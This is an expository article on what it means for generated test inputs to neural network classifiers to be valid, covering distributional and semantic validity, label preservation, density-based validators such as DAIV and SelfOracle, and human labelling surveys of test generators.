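# Kinds of validity for generated neural network test inputs

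## Why a neural network cannot tell a tester which inputs are valid

Software testers check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. They test neural networks the same way, though a network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Collecting real examples with reliable labels takes a lot of work, so since about 2017 researchers have built test input generators, which are programs that create new inputs meant to make a network fail. Sometimes a generator produces a picture that the network plainly gets wrong, but it can also produce one that has no right answer or one that the network will never receive in use. Researchers call both of these kinds of input "invalid", a word that covers several different defects.

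Ordinary software handles bad inputs with preconditions. A precondition is a requirement that the caller of a routine must meet before calling it. The tutorial for the programming language Eiffel describes it as an obligation on the client (the caller) that protects the supplier (the routine). For example, a square-root routine for real numbers requires a number that is not negative. PyTamaro's *ValueError*, a documentation page for the language Python, shows that trying to take the square root of −1 produces the error message "math domain error". Python raises this kind of error when an argument has the right type but an inappropriate value. Here, −1 has the right type because it is a number, but its value is inappropriate because it has no real square root.

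A neural network in effect checks only the type of its input. An image classifier accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal without raising an error.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, formalise the contrast between ordinary software components and neural networks. The specification of an ordinary component maps each valid input to an output and each invalid input to a special error value, e. The code usually implements this by checking the input and returning an error if the check fails. A network typically has no output corresponding to e. Training aims to guarantee that, given a valid input, the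 network agrees with the specification with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee does not cover invalid inputs.

The last layer of a typical classifier turns the network's scores into one number per class, each between 0 and 1, with all of them adding up to 1. The program reports the class with the largest number, so it names a class even for an input that belongs to none of them. That number can be high even when the input is invalid. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) points out that it is fairly easy to construct an image resembling noise that a network classifies as a cheetah with high confidence.

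A tester cannot reliably tell which inputs are valid by looking at the neurons they activate, either. Dola and colleagues used a small digit classifier to compare 100 valid and 100 invalid inputs from one generator, as labeled by a separate model. The neurons that the two sets activated differed by only one out of 52. Invalid inputs from another generator did activate extra neurons, but a tester who did not already know they were invalid would have learned only that more of the network had been active.

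An engineer can add a "none of these" output or put a separate checking program in front of the network. Someone then has to decide what the checker should check for, and different meanings of "valid" require different checks.

### The oracle problem

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers from one large branch of this field and describes the usual loop. The generator alters an existing input, called a seed, and runs the network on the result. It uses the observations to choose the next alteration, and repeats the process until it reaches a target or runs out of computing time.

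The loop can count failures only if it has the right answer for each newly generated input. Testers call the difficulty of getting these answers the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A square-root routine is easy to check by squaring the output and comparing it with the input, but there is no comparable check for whether a picture shows a 5. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) observe in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone with direct access to the correct labels would not need to train a network to approximate them. People can label the new pictures by hand, but labelling every generated test is too expensive.

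Testers usually get around this problem by giving the new input the label of its seed. Dunn and colleagues describe a generator that perturbs a labelled input subject to a similarity constraint, which accepts only perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged. Given such a constraint, any accepted perturbation that makes the network predict a label other than the seed's exposes a fault. Such a constraint is hard to find, so tools instead require the perturbation to be smaller than some ε that a person picked. This is reasonable for pixel changes too small to see, but larger changes may change the correct label. Dunn and colleagues, whose tool makes larger changes, cite their own earlier experiments in which people judged that around 80% of the tests had kept the seed's label.

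If an alteration turns a 5 into a 6 but the test keeps the label 5, a network that correctly answers 6 fails the test, and one that wrongly answers 5 passes. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the inherited label is then neither complete (it rejects some correct behaviour) nor sound (it accepts some incorrect behaviour).

### Datasets and generators

Three image collections appear throughout this literature. MNIST has 70,000 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, each centred on a black background. SVHN has about 600,000 small colour photographs of digits cropped from house number plates, sometimes with a neighbouring digit in view. The version of ImageNet that most testers use has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "pizza".

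Even MNIST's small format allows 256 shades for each of 784 pixels, which makes about 10^1888 possible images, and nearly all of them look like television static. Nobody can specify exactly which images are meaningful. Generators differ mainly in how they keep their search away from the meaningless ones.

Some change pixels directly and rely on staying close to a real image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start from an image that several networks, all trained for the same task, put in the same class c. Their tool, DeepXplore, picks one network j and changes the pixels step by step so as to increase

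Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to class c, f_n(x) is the output of some neuron that no test has activated so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The sum keeps the other networks on class c while the subtracted term drives network j away from it. Once the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and no human has had to look. To keep the images realistic, DeepXplore permits only certain changes: brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly, altering one small rectangle, or scattering tiny black patches like dirt on a lens. DLFuzz, the tool that Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, present, makes do with a single network. It adds faint noise to the seed, under a tight limit on the total change, and reports a failure as soon as the prediction differs from the one for the seed. Tools of this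 kind can reach only the neighbourhoods of the images they start from.

Other generators search the latent space of a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a list of numbers into an image resembling its training data. The latent space is the set of all such lists. Sinvad, the tool of Kang and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a list (400 numbers for MNIST) and whose decoder turns the list back into an image. Sinvad changes the list, decodes it, and keeps the change if the new image is closer to the goal of the search. When Kang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on raw pixels, the result had no overall structure, while the latent search produced something that looked like a digit. They also use Sinvad to look for images on the border between two classes. An inherited label is least trustworthy for these images, because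 even people may be unsure what they show.

Feature Perturbations, the tool of Dunn and colleagues, uses a generative model to create a new image of a given class instead of taking one from a dataset. It uses that class as the label, then shifts the activations in the model's early layers, which tend to encode high-level information about the objects in the picture. Later work uses newer generative models. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adds diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents Detect, which uses the image generator StyleGAN and aims to separate features that are relevant to the task from spurious ones.

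A third approach edits an explicit description of the input. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, which converts an MNIST digit into a vector drawing, a set of smooth curves defined by a few control points. It moves these points slightly and converts the drawing back into pixels. The curves stay smooth, so the result still looks like pen strokes. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar drawings where the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. Riccio and Tonella expect a good network to fail only where a 5 has become unrecognisable or indistinguishable from another digit, such as a 6. The same method works for driving simulators, where the control points describe the bends of a road. But it needs a usable description of the input, and when Riccio and Tonella compared generators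 in 2022, they found none for the complex photographs in ImageNet and left DeepJanus out of that part of the comparison.

### Notation and the four criteria

Let f be the network under test, which assigns one of a fixed set of classes to every input x. Let h be the human labelling function: h(x) is the class that a competent person would assign to x, or "none" if x belongs to no class of the task. Let P be the distribution from which the training data came, s a seed with the label y = h(s), and C the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. For an input x that a generator made from s:

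- *Distributional validity*: x is likely, or typical, under P.
- *Semantic validity*: h(x) is a class and not "none".
- *Label preservation*: h(x) = y.
- *Operational relevance*: x could arise under some condition in C.

The function h is an idealisation, since people disagree. In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella showed each generated digit image to two people, who could label it as one of the ten digits or as not a digit. The researchers set aside the images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

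A reported failure is an input with f(x) ≠ y. A true failure is one for which h(x) is a class and f(x) ≠ h(x). If the input keeps its original label, so that h(x) = y, every reported failure is a true failure and vice versa. If the input no longer has that label, a reported failure may still be a true one by chance. For example, if a 5 has been changed into a 6 and the network answers 8, the network has made a real mistake, but the report wrongly records it as a misclassified 5.

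None of the four criteria involves the network f. They depend on people, the training data, the seed and the place of use, so no output of f can show whether an input meets them. Label preservation also differs from the others because it concerns a pair of inputs. For example, the same picture of a 6 preserves the label if its seed was a 6 but not if its seed was a 5.

Every label-preserving input is semantically valid, because the seed's label y is a class, so if h(x) = y, then h(x) is also a class. The converse is false, since the 5 that became a 6 is semantically valid but does not preserve the seed's label. No other implication holds among the criteria.

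In an invented example, a bank uses a digit reader on paper deposit slips. Customers fill in the slips with the fine pen at the counter, and the scanner glass is often dirty. The training images resemble MNIST, with clean black backgrounds and strokes of every width. They include a fair number of illegible scrawls, because the collectors labelled each image with the digit they had asked the writer to write. A generator alters a handwritten 5 in four ways.

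| Alteration of the 5 | Distributional validity | Semantic validity | Label preservation | Operational relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey haze fills the background | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Strokes collapse into a scrawl | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Lower curve closes into a 6 | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Strokes thicken to marker width | holds | holds | holds | fails |

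The scrawl breaks two criteria because a picture that is not a digit cannot still be a 5. Each of the other alterations breaks only one.

The alterations can also be combined. The shape can be a 5, a 6 or a scrawl, the background clean or hazy, and the pen fine or thick, which makes twelve pictures. Four criteria that each hold or fail would allow sixteen combinations, but a picture that keeps its label must show a digit, which rules out four. The twelve pictures cover all the others. This shows only that these combinations are logically possible. The criteria might still be correlated on real generated images, which would have to be tested by experiment.

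## Distributional validity: is the input likely under the training data?

Distributional validity requires an input to be "likely, or typical" under the training distribution P, but for pictures with hundreds of pixels these two words mean very different things. The most likely input under P can be one that almost never appears in a sample from it.

### Density, typical set and support

The density p(x) measures how concentrated P is around the point x, but it is not a probability. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over that region, so it depends on the region's volume as well as the density there.

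The simplest rule accepts an input x if p(x) exceeds a threshold λ. A tester might choose λ so that the accepted inputs have a total probability of 95%. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many other regions also have a probability of 95%. The percentage alone therefore does not determine which inputs are normal.

The typical-set rule compares x with an average draw from P. Let H be the entropy of P, which is the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from P. The rule accepts x if

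|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some chosen ε. It therefore rejects an input whose density is unusually high as well as one whose density is unusually low. The loosest rule accepts everything in the support of P, which is roughly the set of inputs with p(x) > 0.

These rules can give very different results for a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. Each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 784 squared draws that average 1 each, so it is about 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. Almost every sample therefore lies between 26 and 30 from the origin, close to √784 = 28.

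The density at the origin is e^392, or about 10^170, times the density at distance 28. Even so, the chance of drawing a sample within 14 of the origin is less than one in 10^108, because the region near the origin has very little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 784 dimensions divides its volume by 2^784.

A density threshold that keeps 95% of the probability accepts every point within about 29.2 of the origin, including the origin. The typical-set rule becomes ½·|784 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. With ε = 60, it accepts nearly all samples but rejects the origin, where the left side is 392. The support rule accepts every point because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere.

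*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by centring such a Gaussian on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples never resemble it.

The typical-set rule also fails in some cases. It accepts a point with one coordinate equal to 28 and all the others equal to 0, because that point also lies at distance 28, even though no realistic number of draws would produce it. This happens because the rule depends only on the value of the density at x, not on where x is.

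Support is also hard to use, because a finite dataset does not show where its distribution ends. Le Lan and Dinh add that even slight Gaussian noise on a set of photographs makes the density positive for every possible image, so no image falls outside the support.

### How DAIV and SelfOracle decide

The two automated validators that Riccio and Tonella compared each train a variational autoencoder on the data that trained the network under test, then check how well the autoencoder rebuilds a new image. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the validators use this accuracy instead of computing p(x).

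In 2021, Dola and colleagues introduced a method that Riccio and Tonella call Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV). The encoder turns the image x into a mean and a spread for each number in the latent code, and the program draws a code z from them. The decoder turns z into a mean and a spread for each pixel. The score is the reconstruction probability, which is the density that these pixel distributions give to the original x. An error lowers the score more where the decoder's spread is small, as it should be in the corners of an MNIST image, which are nearly always black. A generator that lightens the background can therefore greatly lower the image's score without changing the digit.

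Training a variational autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against keeping codes close to a standard Gaussian. The reconstruction probability measures only how well the decoder can rebuild x from a code made for x, and does not account for how rare that code is. An unusual image that is easy to rebuild can therefore score well.

DAIV rejects every generated image that scores below a threshold, which is set using a second, "anomalous" dataset. Dola and colleagues require this dataset's images to have the same dimensions as the training images but show different categories. For MNIST they use FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and for SVHN they use CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For each pair, they score both datasets, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F-measure, a number between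 0 and 1 that is high only if the validator catches most anomalies and raises few false alarms. The highest F-measure was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN.

SelfOracle needs no anomalous dataset. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it to warn a self-driving car that it has entered unfamiliar conditions. Its score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the image and those of its reconstruction, so here a high score is bad. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the total roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers with a shape parameter α and a rate parameter β. SelfOracle fits α and β to the errors on the training images. The tester then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is

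θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(e) is the fitted probability of an error no larger than e. For one set of driving images, Stocco and colleagues obtained α = 15. With that shape, the threshold is about 1.5 times the average error for ε = 5%, 1.7 times for ε = 1% and 2.3 times for ε = 0.01%.

The choice of ε matters a lot in practice. In Stocco and colleagues' simulations with one driving network, a version of SelfOracle based on a variational autoencoder gave timely warning of 149 out of 196 crashes and departures from the road at ε = 5%, but only 107 at ε = 1%. At still lower rates it caught almost nothing. Riccio and Tonella set ε to 0.01% when they used SelfOracle to validate test images, because they considered the original test images normal by construction. That is a sensible way to avoid rejecting good images, but ε controls only how many familiar images the validator rejects, not how many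 unfamiliar ones it accepts.

Under DAIV, an input is valid if, roughly, it is rebuilt well enough to be a digit rather than a piece of clothing. If a tester replaced the clothing with handwritten letters, the scores for digits and letters would probably lie closer together, and the best threshold might reject many odd-looking digits that the current one accepts. SelfOracle uses only the training images to set its threshold, so an input is valid if its reconstruction error is no higher than a level that only a fraction ε of those images exceed.

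The same image can be valid under one of these meanings and invalid under another. Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on 100 SVHN images from the generator DeepXplore. SelfOracle accepted 99 of them and DAIV accepted 51. Nearly all the images had reconstruction errors within the range of the training data, but about half fell on the CIFAR-10 side of DAIV's dividing line. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every generated image. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the variety of the training photographs, from which an autoencoder learns enough edges and textures to reconstruct almost any image.

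The choice of generative model also affects the results, even when the anomalous dataset stays the same. Dola and colleagues repeated their procedure with PixelCNN++, which computes a density explicitly. It separated digits from clothing with the same F-measure as the autoencoder, 0.99. But it rejected every image that the generator DLFuzz had made from MNIST digits, while the autoencoder had rejected 36–46% of them for three classifiers and less than 1% for a fourth. A validator's success at separating digits from clothing is therefore poor evidence of how it will classify altered digits, which are the inputs a tester wants to check.

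### The argument from generalisation

The argument for checking whether a test input is likely under P starts from the guarantee that Dola and colleagues describe, a success rate of at least 1 − ε on inputs from P (this ε is an error rate, unrelated to SelfOracle's). The training examples do not determine what the network will do on other inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) mention in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that rotating an MNIST digit can make a network confidently predict another class.

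The next premise is that a test should check what training was supposed to achieve. If so, a failure on an input far from P shows only that the network cannot do something it never learned to do. Such failures also cost money because, as Dola and colleagues note, developers have to examine failed tests by hand. They add that developers may abandon a generator that produces too many strange images.

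I find nothing to dispute in the account of training, but the premise about testing is much weaker.

 

People who install a system care how it performs where they install it, and conditions there may not match P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes such shifts as the norm. Hospitals use different scanners, lane markings differ between cities, and speakers have different accents. A hospital that buys a classifier developed on another hospital's images needs to know whether the classifier fails on the buyer's images. Riccio and Tonella give a similar reason for using generators, since the original dataset often does not represent the inputs the system will receive in the field.

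Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator to which they added darkness, rain, snow and fog, none of which appeared in the training data. In heavy rain at night, the reconstruction error rose above the threshold and the car drove off the road. The high error was useful as a warning to the driver, but a tester who used the same threshold as a validity check would have discarded the failure as invalid.

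The argument would also make most single failures inside P uninformative, because training never ruled them out either. A success rate of 1 − ε is an average over P, and it allows some failures on ordinary inputs. A generator searches for failures, so finding one where p(x) is high does not show that the network misses its target rate. To check the rate, a tester would draw inputs at random from P and count the errors, as testers already do with an ordinary test set.

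The argument works best for a system that refuses unfamiliar inputs. Dola and colleagues sketch a design in which a detector returns an error instead of passing unfamiliar inputs to the network. Provided the detector works, testers could then test the network only on inputs that the detector accepts, and test the detector itself on a wider range.

### When density models prefer the wrong images

An obvious way to check whether an input is likely under the training data is to train a generative model on that data and reject inputs to which it gives a low density. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density by passing an image through a chain of reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. They measured the density of new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while SVHN images of house numbers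 averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so this gap makes the density about 2^3300 times higher for the house numbers, which the model had never seen.

Two other kinds of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Glow trained on FashionMNIST also assigned higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to clothing. The CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A model trained on SVHN, however, does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

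Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) explain the result with an approximation. Suppose that the training distribution P and another distribution Q have the same mean x₀, and let p_θ be the model's density. Then

average of log p_θ under Q − average of log p_θ under P ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p_θ(x₀) · (Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where Σ_Q and Σ_P describe how much the two distributions vary, ∇² log p_θ(x₀) describes how the log density curves around the mean, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the log density curves downwards and Q varies less than P, both factors are negative and the difference is positive. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels, so it gets the higher density. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the origin sits inside the shell of Gaussian samples.

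The approximation is crude, and the derivation of the SVHN result covers only a simplified version of Glow. But the approximation correctly predicted that moving all pixels towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, would raise the density of both datasets. A generator that rewards high density could therefore improve its score just by reducing the image's contrast.

Other researchers blame the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that the effect is expected when a model has the wrong form for its data, and gives an example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at a value highly atypical of the data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the effect mainly to poor optimisation, provided the model is flexible enough, and reports that some more flexible models suffer less from it. Under both explanations, a better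 model might fix the problem.

This problem limits which datasets a validator can work on. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN because generative models trained on those datasets do not show it. Their good F-measures are therefore weak evidence of how well DAIV would work on CIFAR-10.

### Typicality tests and their limits

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing the density threshold with a test for the typical set. They estimate the entropy H by averaging −log p_θ(x) over the training images. They then compute the same average for a batch of new images and measure its distance from H. To set the largest acceptable distance, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and measure how much those averages differ from H.

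With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten SVHN images and wrongly flagged about 1% of in-distribution batches. With batches of two SVHN images, it flagged only 42%. Averaging over a batch smooths out differences between images, but generated test inputs have to be judged one at a time, without that averaging.

Larger batches do not always help. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in 100 classes, and the test flagged only about 20% of its batches even when each batch held 150 images. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs, the densities of faces and CIFAR images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two reliably. An unfamiliar image can have an ordinary density, like the Gaussian point with a single coordinate of 28.

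### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh show that the trouble would remain even if a model reproduced P exactly. Density depends on how a program encodes the input. If a reversible function f re-encodes x, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

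If a pixel's brightness b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a dark value of 0.1 and a bright value of 0.9 have the same density. If a camera stores b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), which is 5 at the dark value and about 0.56 at the bright one, so the dark value has nine times the density of the bright one. If the camera stores √b, the bright value has three times the density of the dark one. The scene is the same in each case, and anyone can convert between the files without losing information.

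Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for any strictly positive density on a convex space and any continuous scoring function that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible encoding in which the density of every point equals its score. The encoding stretches only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, another encoding can swap the densities of any two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. This also defeats typicality tests on single inputs, because a normal point and an abnormal one can swap densities while the entropy stays the same.

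The network under test receives pixels in one particular format, so a defender could argue that the encoding is not arbitrary. Using that format does fix the ranking, but validity then depends on the file format, which engineers rarely choose to make density match anyone's idea of a normal picture. The proofs also concern continuous inputs, and their method does not carry over directly to stored pixels, which take a finite number of values. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of how to discretize inputs causes similar problems.

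Comparing two densities avoids the dependence on encoding. The ratio p(x)/p_B(x), where p_B is the density of a background distribution of abnormal inputs, stays the same under any reversible encoding because the stretching factor cancels. But someone has to specify the background distribution. Li and colleagues derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule, since the probability that x came from outside P depends on both p(x) and how likely x is among inputs from outside P.

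They give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2. −3 looks more unusual than 2 because it has a lower density under the familiar curve. But unfamiliar inputs are often near 2 and almost never near −3, so an input of 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar than an input of −3.

DAIV's anomalous dataset partly serves as a background distribution. It moves the line between valid and invalid images but, unlike a true ratio, does not change the order in which DAIV ranks them.

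### Shifts in class and shifts in appearance

Many detectors examine the classifier itself instead of using a generative model. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about its answer. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity can be used to determine whether an input came from a different distribution.

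In one experiment, feature distances from a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks were poor at picking out pictures of dogs, scoring 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features with cats. Detectors based on uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They can also reject familiar images, because a photograph that shows several objects can leave a classifier unsure even when it comes from ImageNet.

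"Unfamiliar" also covers two kinds of change that a tester should treat differently. In covariate shift, the picture looks different but its correct label stays the same, as when typed digits replace handwritten ones. Such a picture can make a useful test. In semantic shift, the picture shows something that belongs to none of the classes, such as an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, so none of the classifier's possible answers is correct.

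Detector scores do not separate different types of unfamiliar images well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using several types of unfamiliar images. The detectors were good at distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but the scores of the different unfamiliar types overlapped heavily, and identifying an image's type from its scores was much less accurate.

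When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. They argue that for many uses, a network should be able to handle a noisy image or a different scanner. A validator that rejects a digit because of a grey haze behind it removes a test of that ability.

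## Semantic validity: would a human recognise the input?

A person can easily read a 5 through a grey haze that makes an autoencoder reject the image. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one that human experts in the domain recognise, so that a human "can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". To apply this definition, known as semantic validity, a tester has to decide who the human is, how sure that person must be, and which labels count.

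Almost anyone who can read can judge handwritten digits, but other tasks need specialists. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company whose network looks for defects in photographs of power-line equipment. Two trained labellers could spot badly distorted altered photographs. They did not know enough to judge whether an insulator that was cracked in the original still looked cracked, so the company's experts reviewed every image the labellers had passed.

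The word "confidently" doesn't specify how sure a person must be. Someone who hesitantly labels a smudged digit as a 5 has assigned a label, but perhaps not a confident one. In their own survey, Riccio and Tonella asked people for a class but not how sure they were, and relied on a second person's answer instead.

Semantic validity also depends on the label set. *Fooling Examples*, a paper on images that classifiers can name but people cannot, separates the classifier's classes from the larger set of things people can recognise, and gives people an extra answer for unrecognisable images. An answer of "none" from h can therefore mean that the image shows something recognisable outside the classifier's classes, like the car given to an animal classifier, or that it shows no object, like television static. But if the only classes are "car" and "not a car", every image belongs to one of them,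 including static, so no image can be invalid.

### Recognisable but unrealistic images

Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism with the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog. It may look extremely unrealistic, but people may still recognise it as an animal.

DeepJanus turned colour photographs of house numbers from SVHN into black-and-white pictures that kept the digits' outlines. These look very unlike the original photographs, yet for 46 of the 100 pictures, both people who judged the picture recognised a house number. Sinvad's images for ImageNet often had textures and other small details like those in real photographs, but some viewers saw only an incoherent patchwork. A filter that checked for photographic texture would accept these Sinvad images and reject DeepJanus's readable digits.

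### Images that classifiers can name but people cannot

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced many semantically invalid images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, some years before the first test input generators. Their program altered images at random and kept an altered image whenever it raised a network's confidence in some class. One version changed each pixel independently, and its results looked like static. Another computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. Within 50 rounds, the static version had found images that an MNIST classifier assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though none of them looked like a digit. On ImageNet, the static version reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, but the patterns reached a median confidence of 88%.

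Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to divide the space of all images among its classes. The region it gives to a class can be much larger than the part real examples occupy, so an image deep inside the region can be classified with high confidence even if it is far from every example.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a class for unrecognisable images. This did not help on MNIST. After each of 15 rounds of retraining, the program found new unrecognisable images that the network labelled with near certainty. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. They suspect that patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

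Some of the patterns make sense to people who know the label. The "baseball", for example, has red stitching on a white background. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the patterns, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also beat chance when asked "What is this?" with all 48 labels to choose from.

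Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found that, with 48 labels to choose from, people agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images on average, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the labels offered alongside the network's. When people chose between the network's label and three random ones, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fitted the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For example, the network labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" also fit. People seem to have used a colour or a curve to rule out bad answers. Dujmović and colleagues also made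 new static-like images, on which people did no better than chance.

Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Semantic validity requires a person to take the picture for a 5, not just to find 5 the least bad answer. A survey that forces people to choose a label doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it makes images seem more recognisable than they are.

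### Riccio and Tonella's survey

The survey covered five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Each made 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 images for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. The network under test misclassified all 1,080 images.

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. They divided the images among 110 surveys, each with images from every generator. Each image appeared in one survey, which two people answered. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and they rejected the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

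For MNIST and SVHN, people chose between the ten digits and an option for images that showed no digit. ImageNet has too many classes to list, so people chose between the expected class, the class the network had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

An image counted as valid if both people assigned it to one of the task's classes and as invalid if neither did. The researchers discarded the rest. The table shows the percentage of the remaining images that were valid and, in brackets, the percentage of all images on which the two people agreed.

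| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 (93) | 77 (68) | 90 (100) |
| DLFuzz | 100 (99) | 96 (73) | 100 (100) |
| Sinvad | 100 (96) | 90 (74) | 60 (50) |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 (94) | 81 (75) | 100 (100) |
| DeepJanus | 100 (96) | 61 (76) | not run |

DLFuzz, which adds only faint noise, did best overall. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened a digit until the picture was almost entirely white or black. DeepJanus, whose vector drawings suit MNIST but not SVHN, did very well on MNIST and worst of all on SVHN. People found SVHN pictures hard to recognise in general, probably because they are complex and low-resolution.

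### What the percentages leave out

Discarding disagreements removes the borderline images, and this usually makes a generator look better. Suppose that each viewer independently recognises a digit with probability q. The share of valid images among those that remain is then

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

If q is 80%, the published rate would be 94%.

DLFuzz's 96% validity on SVHN covers only the images on which both viewers agreed. Both accepted 70 images, both rejected 3, and they split on 27, so on average a viewer saw a house number in 83.5% of the images. Two people answering at random, each saying yes 83.5% of the time, would agree on about 72% of the images, and 96% of those would count as valid. The survey's figures were 73% and 96%, so the answers give almost no evidence that the two viewers were picking out the same bad images. DLFuzz changes its seeds very little, so blur in the original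 photographs may explain many of the splits. The researchers could have checked this by also showing people the unaltered seeds.

Viewers agreed more often than chance on which of DeepJanus's SVHN images were readable. They split on 24 images, whereas random answers at the observed rate would have split them on about 49.

Sinvad's 60% validity on ImageNet is very uncertain because it is based on only 10 images, 6 of which were valid. The viewers disagreed on the other 10 of its 20 images.

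Another kind of ambiguity can stay in the data. If one person sees a 3 and the other sees a 5, the picture is valid by this rule because both see a digit. But a human probably could not "confidently" assign either label when opinion is that divided.

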